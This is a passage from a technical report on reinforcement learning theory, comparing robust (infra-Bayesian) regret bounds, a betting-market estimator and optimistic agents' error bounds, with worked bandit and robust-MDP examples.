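and the pessimist's wealth by 1 + κ(E_μ[r] − r). If the prices were the true probabilities, each of these factors would have an expectation of 1, so every bet is fair at the market's own odds. When the prices already lie inside M(a), the first factor is exactly 1 for every outcome, and the bettor neither gains nor loses.

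### One round of the market

Suppose the only action is to take a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. The chance of heads is at least 0.8 under hypothesis A and at most 0.2 under hypothesis B. The pessimist starts with half the wealth, and the two other bettors start with a quarter each. For T = 100, κ is about 0.083.

Without the pessimist, the price of heads would be 0.5, halfway between the two credal sets. The pessimist lowers it to 0.456. The bets then work out as follows:

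| Bettor | Wealth before | Factor if heads | Wealth after heads | Factor if tails | Wealth after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.250 | 1.390 | 0.348 | 0.673 | 0.168 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 1.251 | 0.313 |
| Pessimist | 0.500 | 0.955 | 0.477 | 1.038 | 0.519 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 1.000 | | 1.000 |

In the next round, the price of heads is 0.57 if the coin landed heads and 0.36 if it landed tails. If the true chance of heads is 0.8, A's bettor gains 25% on average in this round. The bettor for a third hypothesis, that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.7, would not bet at a price of 0.456.

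The total is the same in both columns because RUE sets the prices to minimize the weighted sum. At the minimum, a small change in the prices in any direction leaves the sum unchanged to first order. If the prices move slightly towards certainty of heads, each bettor's term falls at a rate equal to that bettor's profit when the coin lands heads, or rises at a rate equal to its loss. These rates add up to zero, so the bettors' profits and losses on heads also add up to zero. The same holds for tails, and for each outcome when there are more than two.

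This argument fails if the price of some outcome is zero. RUE therefore includes another bettor, which has a negligible share of the wealth and assigns equal probability to every outcome. This keeps every price above zero.

### Why the estimates are accurate

The inaccuracy bound β limits the total squared distance from the guesses to any true hypothesis M. With |H| hypotheses in the class, M's bettor starts with a wealth of 1/(2|H|) and can never own more than 1. The product of its factors F₁, F₂, …, F_T is therefore at most 2|H|, so

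Σ ln Fₜ ≤ ln(2|H|).

It remains to show that these factors are large when the prices are inaccurate. Divide each 1/Fₜ by its expected value given the past. The product of these ratios has an expectation of 1, so the probability that it exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

Σ ln Fₜ ≥ −Σ ln E[1/Fₜ] − ln(1/δ).

Suppose nature draws the outcome from μ_M, the distribution on which the bettor bets. Leaving the D² term out of Fₜ can only increase 1/Fₜ, so

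E[1/Fₜ] ≤ Σ μ_M(o) · √(μ(o)/μ_M(o)) = Σ √(μ(o)·μ_M(o)) = 1 − D²(μ → M(a)).

Nature may choose another distribution in M(a), but this inequality still holds. The credal set is convex and μ_M is its closest point to the prices, so moving from μ_M towards any other point in the set can't bring nature closer to them. Since −ln(1 − x) is at least x, each round adds at least its expected D² to the right-hand side of the lower bound. Combining the two bounds gives

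Σ E[D²] ≤ ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ) = ln(2|H|/δ).

Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 0.7 to this bound. Appel and Kosoy note that Bayesian updating has nearly the same bound for ordinary models, so the extra generality of credal sets barely reduces accuracy.

### Why they are not too optimistic

The optimism bound α follows from the pessimist's wealth, which starts at about 1/2 and so can at most double. Let gₜ be the amount by which the prices overestimate the reward in round t. Then

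Σ ln(1 + κgₜ) ≤ ln 2.

For x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². Because each gₜ is between −1 and 1, it follows that

Σ gₜ ≤ (ln 2)/κ + Tκ.

Small bets earn the pessimist too little, and large ones expose it to too much random variation. At κ = √(ln 2 / T), the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(T ln 2). This limits the overestimate relative to the rewards the agent actually receives. Azuma's inequality, which also appeared in the analysis of MERL, adds √(2T ln(1/δ)) to cover the difference between actual and expected rewards. The result is

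α = √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

In the earlier example of excessive optimism, the estimator kept predicting 0.9 for an arm that returned 0.8, and the true hypothesis allowed both values. The true hypothesis's bettor would not bet against that prediction, but the pessimist's wealth grows by a fraction 0.1κ every round. With a million rounds, κ is 0.00083, and the pessimist would double its wealth after about 8,300 rounds. RUE must therefore lower its prediction before then.

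### The link to Garrabrant induction

Using a market to produce probabilities is older than RUE. Appel and Kosoy credit several predecessors, including defensive forecasting, which Shafer, Vovk and Takemura described in 2005, and the work of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that an agent could compute in principle but has not computed, such as the trillionth digit of π. In Garrabrant induction, the probability of a mathematical statement is its price in a market where the traders are computer programs. The market sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

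Infra-Bayesianism also grew out of thinking about logical uncertainty, and Kosoy regards the 2025 algorithm as closely connecting the two theories. The agent forms its beliefs much as a Garrabrant inductor does, then acts on them using an infra-Bayesian trade-off between exploration and reward. She adds that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would have to include the agent's reasoning about its own thinking.

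As I understand it, RUE is connected to Garrabrant's work through how the market sets its prices. But RUE's bettors come from a fixed list of hypotheses and bet only on the next observation, while Garrabrant's traders can be any efficient programs and bet on statements whose truth may take a very long time to establish.

### Infinite classes

RUE needs a finite list of bettors. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy use the *covering number* N(H, ε), the fewest hypotheses in the class such that every member lies within ε of one of them for every action. (Distance here is the larger of the two one-sided Hellinger distances.)

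The true hypothesis is usually not on such a finite list, and its nearest neighbour on the list may be false. Credal sets allow us to fix this by replacing each listed hypothesis N with a *fattened* model, which assigns each action all distributions within ε of N's credal set for that action. If the true hypothesis lies within ε of N, its credal sets lie inside the fattened ones, so the fattened model is also true. The theorem for finite classes then applies unchanged to the fattened models.

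The cost is some loss of precision. Prices that satisfy the fattened model can be as far as 2ε from the true hypothesis. Including this error gives

β ≤ 2 ln(2N(H, ε)/δ) + 8Tε²,

for whichever ε makes the bound smallest. The optimism bound stays the same.

For a million rounds, a good choice of ε is about 0.00035, and about 1,570 coins then cover the class of all coins with an exact chance of heads. With δ equal to one in a million, β is at most about 45. If the class instead contains every interval of chances, such as "between 0.4 and 0.7", the covering number is at most about 1,570², or 2.5 million, because each interval has two endpoints. But β rises only to about 59, because it depends on the logarithm of the covering number.

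The logarithm also leads to a notion of dimension. The *Minkowski–Bouligand dimension* of a class is the limit (strictly, the upper limit) of

ln N(H, ε) / ln(1/ε)

as ε goes to zero. (The paper's displayed definition leaves out the first logarithm, but the calculation that follows it needs one.) It is 1 for the exact coins and 2 for the intervals. In a class of dimension d, β is of order log(1/δ) + d·log T, as in the classical theory.

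### Linear bandits

Kosoy's earlier bound for robust linear bandits grew with the square of Z, the number of parameters. Appel and Kosoy reduce this to Z by combining RUE with a bound on the DEC. They assume finite sets of arms and outcomes, but the sizes of these sets don't appear in the result. As before, W is the number of equations per arm, and R and the sine describe the geometry of the class. For small ε,

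dec^f_ε(H) ≤ 16 · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WZ) · ε ln(1/ε).

The proof first uses a minimax theorem to show that the agent can do as well moving first as it can when it knows how the opponent weights the hypotheses. An agent that knows the weights can sample a hypothesis according to them and take the best action under it, much as in Thompson sampling. Its regret can be large only if its guess is far from what a hypothesis predicts for that hypothesis's best action.

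Linearity limits how often this can happen. Consider all parameter vectors for which the guess has an average squared error of at most ε² over the actions the agent might take. On a randomly drawn action, the largest squared error among them is on average at most Zε². This limit is exact for Z unrelated, equally likely arms, because for each arm there is a hypothesis under which the guess is wrong by ε√Z on that arm and correct on the others.

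The estimator contributes another factor. The covering number of the class is at most

(4(1/sine + 1)RZ/ε² + 1)^Z,

so its dimension is at most 2Z, and β is of order Z log T. E2D uses the radius ε = √(β/T), which is about √(Z/T) apart from logarithms. Multiplying the bound on the DEC by T gives a total regret of

Õ( Z · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT) ).

One √Z comes from the difficulty of exploring and the other from the difficulty of estimating. For ordinary linear bandits, the dependence on the number of features is now the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

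In the earlier example of the doctor, replacing Z² with Z in the bound for finitely many outcomes makes the bound drop below T after about 72,000 months instead of about 7 million, which is still far too long.

The doctor also could not run the algorithm. With that example's parameters and ε = 0.01, the formula for the covering number gives about 10⁷⁰ hypotheses, each of which would need its own bettor. The regret bound can still be moderate because it depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 160.

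### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* (RMDP) is an MDP that assigns each state and action a credal set over the next reward and state. Nature picks a distribution from this set at every step, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Most research on learning RMDPs concerns agents that train in a simulation and then act in the real world. It assumes that each credal set is a ball around the simulation's distribution, and that the training data come from that distribution. Appel and Kosoy study an agent that learns directly from the real environment, and they don't restrict the shape of the credal sets. They mention a 2013 paper by Lim, Xu and Mannor with a similar aim, but in that paper each credal set is either a single distribution or a set the agent already knows.

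There are S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. As before, each episode is one round, in which the action is a complete policy and the observation is the whole trajectory. Appel and Kosoy assume that nature can always keep the agent's expected reward for the rest of the episode to at most 1.

The first obstacle is the number of policies. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic ones, so treating each policy as a separate arm gives a useless bound. Appel and Kosoy instead measure the distance between a guess and a hypothesis step by step, adding up the expected errors in the predicted transitions. With this distance, the fuzzy DEC is at most

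2 · √(2(HSA + 1)) · ε.

A bandit with 2(HSA + 1) arms has the same bound. In this example, that is 402 arms.

The proof uses an exploration bonus for each state at each step. If the agent reaches a state at a given step with probability P, the bonus there is at most 2A/(γP), where γ is the penalty in the offset DEC. Rarely visited states can have large bonuses, but the agent seldom receives them, so each of the HS combinations of step and state adds at most P · 2A/(γP) = 2A/γ to the expected total bonus.

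The construction is circular because the policy depends on the bonuses and the bonuses depend on how often the policy reaches each state. Appel and Kosoy use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable policy exists, but the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

Estimation is the second obstacle. A credal set over next states can have any convex shape, so the class of RMDPs has infinite dimension and the covering-number bound is of no help. Appel and Kosoy therefore estimate a much smaller class of *partial halfspace* models. For each step and state, such a model recommends one action and makes a single claim about it:

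E[f(next state) + reward] ≥ c,

where f assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. The model leaves the results of all other actions completely open.

Suppose a robot needs a cup and can ask a person to pass it. In the full RMDP, the person does so at least 60% of the time, and the model may also contain many details about what else the person might do. The robot can guarantee itself a further reward of 0.8 if it has the cup and 0.3 if it doesn't. Asking gives no immediate reward, so it guarantees 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6. The surrogate model keeps only the recommended action, which is asking, the values f = 0.8 with the cup and f = 0.3 without it, and the guarantee c = 0.6.

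Every RMDP in the original class has a surrogate of this kind. If the RMDP is true, so is its surrogate, and low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the RMDP. The agent can therefore learn what an RMDP guarantees without learning the RMDP itself.

A surrogate has S + 1 numbers for each of the HS combinations of step and state, or about HS² in total. Appel and Kosoy build a separate market for this class, in which most bettors bet on a single transition instead of a whole model. Its β is of order HS², apart from logarithms. With ε = √(β/T), the regret is of order T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T), which gives

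Õ( √(H²S³AT) ).

### Comparison with the earlier bound for games

An RMDP is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the distributions from the credal sets. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already proved a regret bound for such games when the learner can't see the opponent's moves. The bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has, which matters for RMDPs because a credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions.

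Their bound is Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)), but it allows a reward of up to 1 at each step and thus up to H per episode. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, it becomes H(SAT²)^(1/3). Without constants and logarithms, the newer bound is lower when

H · √(S³AT) < H · (SAT²)^(1/3), that is, when T > S⁷A.

With 10 states and 2 actions, this takes 20 million episodes. (Without the adjustment for rewards, the crossover for episodes of 10 steps would seem to come after only 20.) The table gives both bounds for 10 steps, divided by the number of episodes:

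| Episodes | Newer bound, of order √T | Older bound, of order T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

The crossover point grows so quickly with the number of states that the older bound is better in many realistic cases. With 20 states, the newer bound becomes better only after about 2.6 billion episodes.

Tian and colleagues left open whether a better rate than T^(2/3) was possible. They could not prove a √T rate for their own algorithm even against an opponent with a fixed policy, which turns the game into an ordinary MDP. Appel and Kosoy's result settles the question of the rate, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has a regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. An algorithm by Xie and colleagues comes close, but it has to observe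 the opponent's action. In an RMDP, this would mean seeing which distribution nature chose, but the agent sees only the outcome.

Both bounds measure regret against the maximin value. According to Appel and Kosoy, Tian and colleagues also proved that regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponential in the number of steps per episode. A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. The agent enters 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps and receives a reward of 1 at the end only if it has entered a secret code. It gets no earlier feedback on whether its entries are correct.

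The best policy in hindsight enters the correct code every time and earns 1 per episode. The agent has to search among about a million codes, which takes about half a million episodes on average. But if the RMDP allows nature to withhold the reward whatever the agent enters, the maximin value is 0, and the agent has no regret relative to that value during the search.

### Counting mistakes with set-valued predictions

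*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that assign each situation a set of possible labels, without probabilities. The learner may also predict several labels. Its prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no "predictably wrong" label, meaning one that the true hypothesis rules out.

Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or cloud, but not sun, after an overcast day. A forecaster who predicts "rain or cloud" is certain to be correct, and one who predicts only rain is correct if it rains. One who predicts "rain, cloud or sun" is always wrong, so a forecaster can't avoid mistakes by being as vague as possible.

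The last forecaster may not notice the error, because a rainy day doesn't show that sun was impossible. Kosoy relates the problem to *apple tasting*, in which a learner sorts good apples from bad ones but can check an apple only by biting into it. She also mentions recommendation algorithms, lossless compression and dynamical systems with more than one possible next state as natural applications.

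Her main result is that, for every hypothesis class, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors. No class has an optimal bound of order N^(1/3) or N^(3/4), for example.

In a related problem, the learner gives one answer when several may be acceptable. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes learners that find out whether their answer was acceptable from those that don't. Its realizable case assumes that some hypothesis in the class gives exactly the set of acceptable answers in every round. The paper also considers regret without this assumption.

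## What each guarantee assumes and promises

Both lines of theory restrict the environment, though in different ways, and let the agent use any policy. Sunehag and Hutter contrast this approach with research that allows general environments but limits the agent to a finite set of policies. Kosoy and Pathak see little hope in that alternative for large problems. Regret against the best policy in a set grows with the square root of the set's size, and in reinforcement learning, guarantees that assume nothing about the environment usually require far too much data. Some assumption about the environment is therefore hard to avoid.

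### The assumptions one by one

The finite error bounds for optimistic agents, such as those for MERL, assume that the true environment is in the class (realizability). The guarantee for the multiple-prior agent assumes dominance instead. An agent that relies on dominance should never delete a hypothesis because, as Sunehag and Hutter note, deletion would only worsen the guarantee. An agent that relies on realizability has to delete false hypotheses, or it may act on them forever.

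The robust theorem assumes only that the environment is consistent with at least one model in the class. A designer can always meet this condition by adding a model that allows every outcome. It is harder to ensure that at least one such model guarantees enough reward to be useful.

The difference matters most when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe a game between Alice and Bob, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's has to be outside it, and Alice's assumption about Bob is false. This is the *grain of truth problem*, which remains unsolved for general, natural classes. Alice can avoid it by using a robust hypothesis, which leaves unspecified whatever she can't predict about Bob.

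Counting members is a poor way to compare the sizes of the two kinds of class, because each environment is one exact rule, while a single robust model, such as "arm 1 has a mean of at least 0.6", is consistent with infinitely many environments. Both lines of research have theorems for finite classes and for infinite classes that a finite list can approximate. For countable classes, optimistic agents have error bounds that grow with time, but only in deterministic environments. Countable classes of robust models are known to be learnable in the limit, but that result gives no rate.

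The theories differ in how the past may affect the environment. In the optimistic theorems, an environment may respond to its whole history, but only by one fixed rule, which must be in the class. In the robust theorem of 2025, the past may influence which distribution nature picks from a credal set, in ways that no hypothesis describes, but it may not change the credal set itself.

The agents also start with different information, most notably about reward. In the optimistic theory, the environment supplies a reward with each observation, so every hypothesis has to predict rewards. A robust agent knows the reward function and calculates its reward from its action and observation. It would know before its first game of chess that checkmate is worth 1, whereas an optimistic agent might have to learn this by playing.

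| | Optimistic agent | MERL | Robust agent (E2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The class contains the true environment, or every prior dominates it | The class contains the true environment | The environment is consistent with some model in the class |
| Size of the class | Finite, compact or countable | Finite or compact | Finite, or with finite covering numbers |
| Restarts | Not needed | Not needed | The same actions and credal sets in every round |
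| Influence of the past | Unlimited, but by a fixed rule in the class | Unlimited, but by a fixed rule in the class | Unlimited within fixed credal sets |
| Told in advance | Class, γ, and a deletion threshold or budget where needed | Class, γ, ε, δ | Class, reward function, T, δ |
| Benchmark | Best value from the current history | Best value from the current history | Maximin value times the number of rounds |

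### An arm that tires

Suppose arm 2 of a bandit always pays 0.55. Arm 1 pays 1 or 0, and its mean starts at 1.0. Each pull of arm 1 lowers its mean by 0.1, to a minimum of 0.6. Each pull of arm 2 raises arm 1's mean by 0.1, to a maximum of 1.0.

An optimistic agent with a class of only two models can make infinitely many ε-errors if an arm's mean changes over time. In this example, both models are bandits with fixed means, and γ is 0, so only the next reward matters. Both models correctly give arm 2 a mean of 0.55, but one gives arm 1 a mean of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The agent starts with arm 1 because its mean could be 0.9. Arm 1's true mean soon falls to 0.6, and its rewards then fit 0.5 far better than 0.9. Under the 2012 likelihood test with a threshold of 0.0001, the agent deletes the 0.9 model after about 40 pulls. The remaining model rates arm 1 below arm 2, so the agent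 switches permanently to arm 2. Four rounds later, arm 1's mean returns to 1.0 and stays there, which leaves the agent 0.45 short of the best action at every later step.

The theorem doesn't apply here, so this doesn't contradict it. Its proof first shows that the true environment probably passes the test, which requires the class to contain that environment, and here it doesn't. Dominance also fails. If the agent alternated between the two arms, starting with arm 1, arm 1 would give a reward of 1 every time. The 0.9 model assigns 100 such rewards in a row a probability of about 0.00003, and this probability approaches zero as the run continues.

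A finer class might help the agent in practice. If it contained a model with a mean of 0.6, the agent would probably end up pulling arm 1 at every step, and the mean would stay at 0.6 as predicted. But with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, every step would still count as an error, because pulling arm 1 forever has a value of 6.0, while resting it for four rounds and then alternating has a value of about 7.05.

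The robust agent has eleven models of the form "arm 1 has a mean of at least c", for c = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, each with the correct value for arm 2. The seven models with c up to 0.6 are true. The most favourable true model, c = 0.6, guarantees 0.6 per round, so E2D's expected total reward over T rounds is at least 0.6T minus a regret that becomes negligible per round as T grows. The same guarantee holds for any other rule for moving the mean between 0.6 and 1.0, even one designed to frustrate the agent, and the agent doesn't have to know or learn the rule.

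It may, however, miss the extra reward that knowledge of the rule would bring. The expected totals over 1,000 rounds are as follows:

| Behaviour | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Alternate, starting with arm 1 | 775 |
| Always pull arm 1 | 601 |
| Optimist with two fixed-mean models | about 553 |
| Always pull arm 2 | 550 |

The benchmark is 600, so an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret on any true model, although alternating would earn 174 more. The robust agent might discover the better pattern, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this. The loss can also be larger. If arm 2 paid 0.65 and "at least 0.6" were the strongest true claim about arm 1 in the class, an agent that always pulled arm 2 would meet the benchmark even if arm 1 paid 1 every time.

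The benchmark from adversarial bandits would not fix this. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that it uses short-term counterfactuals, meaning the reward a fixed arm would have given in each round, given the actual past. When the agent alternates, arm 1 has a mean of 1.0 in the rounds when the agent pulls it and 0.9 in the others, so the benchmark is 950 and the agent's regret is 175. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret. The benchmark ranks the agent that earns 601 above the one that earns 775 because it ignores how far arm 1's mean would have fallen if the alternating agent had pulled it every round.

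### One history without restarts

If the optimistic agent's class also contained the exact rule for the tiring arm, realizability would hold again and the 2012 theorem would apply. With high probability, the agent would eventually come within any chosen ε of the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, an agent that close to the best policy could not keep pulling arm 1 forever. MERL and BayesExp would also have a bound on the number of errors along the way. The arm would not need to be reset between attempts, and Lattimore and colleagues do not assume ergodicity.

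The robust theorem can't use the exact rule in this form. If each pull is a round, the credal set for arm 1 has to allow every mean that arm 1 might have after any history, so the best true guarantee is 0.6.

Longer rounds improve this guarantee. Suppose a round consists of 100 pulls and an action is a plan for all of them. One plan is to rest arm 1 for four pulls and then alternate. Even if arm 1 is exhausted when the round begins, this plan earns an expected 76.6, or 0.766 per pull. The model "this plan earns at least 76.6 in expectation" is therefore true in every round, and it describes much less of the world than the full rule does. But the set of actions is much larger, because there are about 10³⁰ fixed sequences of 100 pulls. The agent needs a class with enough structure to make learning about so many plans feasible.

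This works because four rests undo any damage from earlier rounds. Suppose instead that arm 1 pays 1 but jams permanently if the agent pulls it three times in a row, so that the third pull and all later pulls of arm 1 pay 0. The best policy repeats two pulls of arm 1 and one of arm 2, for an average of 0.85. In the robust theory, a model is now true only if it allows arm 1 to pay 0, since arm 1 does so after some histories. The benchmark is 0.55, from arm 2, and longer rounds don't help because the jam is permanent.

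An optimistic agent can permanently jam arm 1 even when its class contains the true rule, that arm 1 jams. In this example, the class has one other hypothesis, that arm 1 always pays 1, and both are deterministic. Expected reward is higher under the false hypothesis, so the agent pulls arm 1 three times and jams it. With γ = 0.9, it makes three errors of more than 1 in value. From then on it pulls arm 2 and makes no errors, because the resulting value of 5.5 is the best still attainable, down from about 8.65 at the start. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent earns about 550 instead of 850, even though its error bound holds throughout.

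This is a mild form of the problem Sunehag and Hutter warn about, which is that error bounds do not directly guarantee good performance. The bounds show that an agent learns well from its experience, but that experience can still be ruinous. They are directly meaningful if the environment is *safe*, that is, if the best attainable value is the same after every history that can occur. The tiring arm comes fairly close to this condition, but the jamming arm is far from it.

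The proposal to have a pessimist rule out disastrous actions before the optimist chooses would keep the arm from jamming. If a permanent jam counts as a disaster, the pessimist forbids a third pull in a row. The two hypotheses then make the same predictions about everything the agent is still allowed to do, and the agent earns 0.85 per round from the start.

If arm 1 never actually jams, the agent could have earned 1 in every round, so it loses 0.15 per round forever. This loss does not count as an error, because the bounds now apply to the environments that remain after the pessimist has removed some actions, and the best policy in those environments earns 0.85 per round. The proposal protects the agent by lowering its benchmark, much as the robust theory does.

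### Optimism across models and pessimism within them

The maxmax and maximin rules look like opposites, but the robust theory needs both. The reason is Appel and Kosoy's observation that low regret on every model means earning about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. If the regret is at most R on each model M, then

expected total ≥ T · max over true M of v(M) − R.

Vaguer true models don't lower the reward the agent must earn. In the example of the tiring arm, this applies to the models with c below 0.6, which are also true.

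The agent isn't told which models are true, so it can't rule out a favourable model until the evidence is against it. Suppose it alternated between the arms from the start. Arm 1 would give a reward of 1 every time, just as it would if it never tired. If it never tires, the model "arm 1 has a mean of at least 1" is true, and alternating has a regret of 0.225 per round on that model. An algorithm with low regret on the whole class therefore can't alternate indefinitely without testing this model by pulling arm 1 several times in succession. Once it has seen the arm tire, it can return to alternating. The requirement of low regret on every model makes the agent optimistic under both IUCB and E2D, even though E2D never explicitly selects the most favourable hypothesis.

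The simplest learner that Kosoy and Pathak describe is optimistic because it underestimates the range of outcomes nature can choose. For each arm, it keeps a set of expected outcomes that it believes nature can choose. If an arm's set is empty, the learner pulls that arm to find out more. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its set. The sets start small, so the worst cases tend to look better than they are. When an arm's average outcome falls outside its set, the learner enlarges the set.

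In the earlier disc of outcomes, the horizontal coordinate is the reward. Suppose an arm has so far averaged a reward of 0.3 at a height of 0.6. The learner may expect about 0.3 from it again. If the next average is 0.1 at the same height, and we ignore noise, the learner can infer that nature is able to reach every point of the disc on the line through these two points, because the constraints on nature are linear. That includes the left end, where the reward is −0.8. The arm's worst case falls sharply, and the learner may switch to another arm. If nature instead always stays at 0.3, the learner never discovers that −0.8 was possible, but it loses nothing as a result.

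How a designer divides possibilities among hypotheses therefore decides where the agent is optimistic. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish two ways of combining models in their proof-of-concept agent for problems without states. A *classical mixture* gives the models weights and averages their values. A *Knightian mixture*, named after the economist Frank Knight, puts them in one set without weights and takes the worst case. Return to the two bandits in which arm 1 has a fixed mean of 0.9 or 0.5 and arm 2 pays 0.55:

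| Treatment of the two bandits | Value of arm 1 | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic choice between two hypotheses | 0.9 | Arm 1 |
| Classical mixture with equal weights | 0.7 | Arm 1 |
| Knightian mixture | 0.5 | Arm 2 |

In the last row, the benchmark is 0.55 even if arm 1's mean is 0.9, and the agent has no reason to find out whether it is. If the two bandits are separate hypotheses in a robust class, the benchmark is 0.9 when the bandit with that mean is the true one, and the agent has to test for it. It is therefore better to use separate hypotheses for uncertainty that the agent can resolve by acting, and to keep uncertainty it can't resolve, such as the daily movements of the tiring arm when nobody knows the rule, inside a single hypothesis.

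Aryal and colleagues also check that their agent reduces to an ordinary Bayesian one when every set has a single relevant element and all mixtures are classical. Robust regret similarly reduces to ordinary bandit regret when every credal set contains exactly one distribution, because the maximin value is then the expected reward of the best action and only one environment is consistent with each model. In this case, regret is also the sum over all rounds of the expected gap V*(h) − V^π(h) at γ = 0. The size of this gap determines whether an optimistic agent has made an ε-error.

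Single distributions are sufficient for this but not necessary. Kosoy and Pathak show that ordinary linear bandits are a special case of their setting by using credal sets that contain every distribution with a given mean. Nature can change the distribution in each round but not the mean, so the benchmark is still the expected reward of the best arm. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits already tolerates such changes, even if the shape of the distribution depends on the whole history. The tiring arm is a problem for such an algorithm because the arm's mean changes.

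The benchmarks are the same only if rounds restart. After the jam, the optimistic agent's value gap is zero at every step, even though an agent that had known the rule from the start would still earn 0.30 more per round.

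## How the rates compare, and how tight they are

Comparing a bound on ε-errors with a bound on regret requires a setting where both apply. The simplest is a series of independent rounds with ordinary models, where γ is 0 and the benchmark is the expected reward of the best action. Neither Lattimore and colleagues nor Appel and Kosoy make this comparison, so the conversions and numerical examples here are this report's own calculations from the published theorems.

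### From error counts to regret

Suppose an agent makes at most N/ε² ε-errors. This is the 2013 bound at γ = 0, without constants and logarithms. An error loses at most 1 in reward, and any other round loses at most ε. Over T rounds, the regret is therefore at most

εT + N/ε².

The best choice of ε is (2N/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret bound of about 1.9 · N^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For 100 hypotheses and a million rounds, ε is 0.058 and the bound is about 88,000. Errors account for 29,000 of this, and the other rounds account for the rest. The best possible regret in a bandit with 100 arms is of order √(NT), which is 10,000 for the same number of rounds.

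*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an error bound for a single ε can't guarantee a better regret rate than T^(2/3). (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for sample-complexity guarantees.) The counterexample is an agent that takes the worst action as often as the error bound permits and then loses ε in every later round. With the numbers above, its regret is about 86,000. If ε stays fixed while T grows, the regret grows in proportion to T.

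MERL can behave like a mild version of this agent, because it stops exploring once the surviving models agree to within ε/4. Suppose ε is 0.058 and two models survive. Option a has a mean of 0.505 in both, while option b has a mean of 0.500 in the first and 0.510 in the second. The models differ by 0.010, which is less than ε/4, so MERL follows the first one and takes option a forever. If the second model is true, MERL loses 0.005 per round, or 5,000 in a million rounds. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic version takes option b forever and loses the same amount if the first model is true.

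A stronger guarantee avoids the loss in conversion. An algorithm is *uniform-PAC* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error bound holds for every ε at once. With 100 hypotheses and a bound of N/ε², at most 400 rounds could then lose more than 0.5, at most 10,000 could lose more than 0.1, and so on. The first conversion charged a full 1 for each of 29,000 errors, although most of them must be much smaller. Adding up the losses at every scale gives a regret of at most

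2√(NT) − N,

or 19,900 in this example.

Dann and colleagues achieve such a guarantee with UBEV, an optimistic algorithm for episodic MDPs. UBEV never stops learning from new data, so its confidence intervals must stay valid forever. After n observations, their width is of order √(log log n / n). Many earlier algorithms used a width of √(log T / n), which slowly increases for an action the agent has stopped taking, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. In simulations on random MDPs with up to 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a nearly identical algorithm with the wider intervals. The definition of uniform-PAC also applies to bandits, but not to a single endless history, which is the setting of MERL's theorem.

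For γ = 0, MERL's proof already contains most of what is needed. It limits the number of tests separately for each size of disagreement between models, to about N/Δ² for disagreements of size Δ. An optimistic agent never loses more than Δ in such a test, so the tests in each band cost at most about N/Δ in total. The bands add up to about N/ε, and all other rounds together cost at most εT/4. If the agent knows T and sets ε to about √(N/T), its regret is of order √(NT), up to logarithms. The T^(2/3) rate therefore comes from how the theorem summarises the proof. (With the proof's constants, the improved bound would still be above T until T reached about a billion.)

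Conversely, low regret doesn't imply a finite number of errors. Dann and colleagues warn that even an algorithm with optimal regret might give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. They also prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite error bound for small ε in every two-armed bandit. Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 0.55, and arm 2 has a mean of either 0.50 or 0.60. If arm 2 is worse, an agent with a finite error bound must have some chance of never pulling it again after finitely many pulls. The same observations are possible when arm 2 is better, and the agent then loses 0.05 per round forever. The result doesn't rule out uniform-PAC algorithms, because their regret bounds may fail with probability δ.

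Robust regret gives even less information about individual rounds. If the maximin value is 0.5, an agent that earns 0.9 in half the rounds and 0.2 in the others has no regret, even though it falls 0.3 short of that value half the time.

### Paying for the size of the class

In some classes, both theories give a number of rounds to reach a given accuracy that is proportional to the number of hypotheses. Suppose one of N arms gives a reward with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the others with probability 1/2. The error bound for ε just below Δ is about N/Δ². The DEC is of order ε√N at the relevant scale, which gives a regret of about √(NT), or √(N/T) per round. The per-round regret falls below Δ once T exceeds N/Δ², so the number of rounds needed is proportional to N even though the regret bound grows only as √N. For Δ = 0.05, both calculations give 40,000 rounds with 100 arms and 160,000 with 400.

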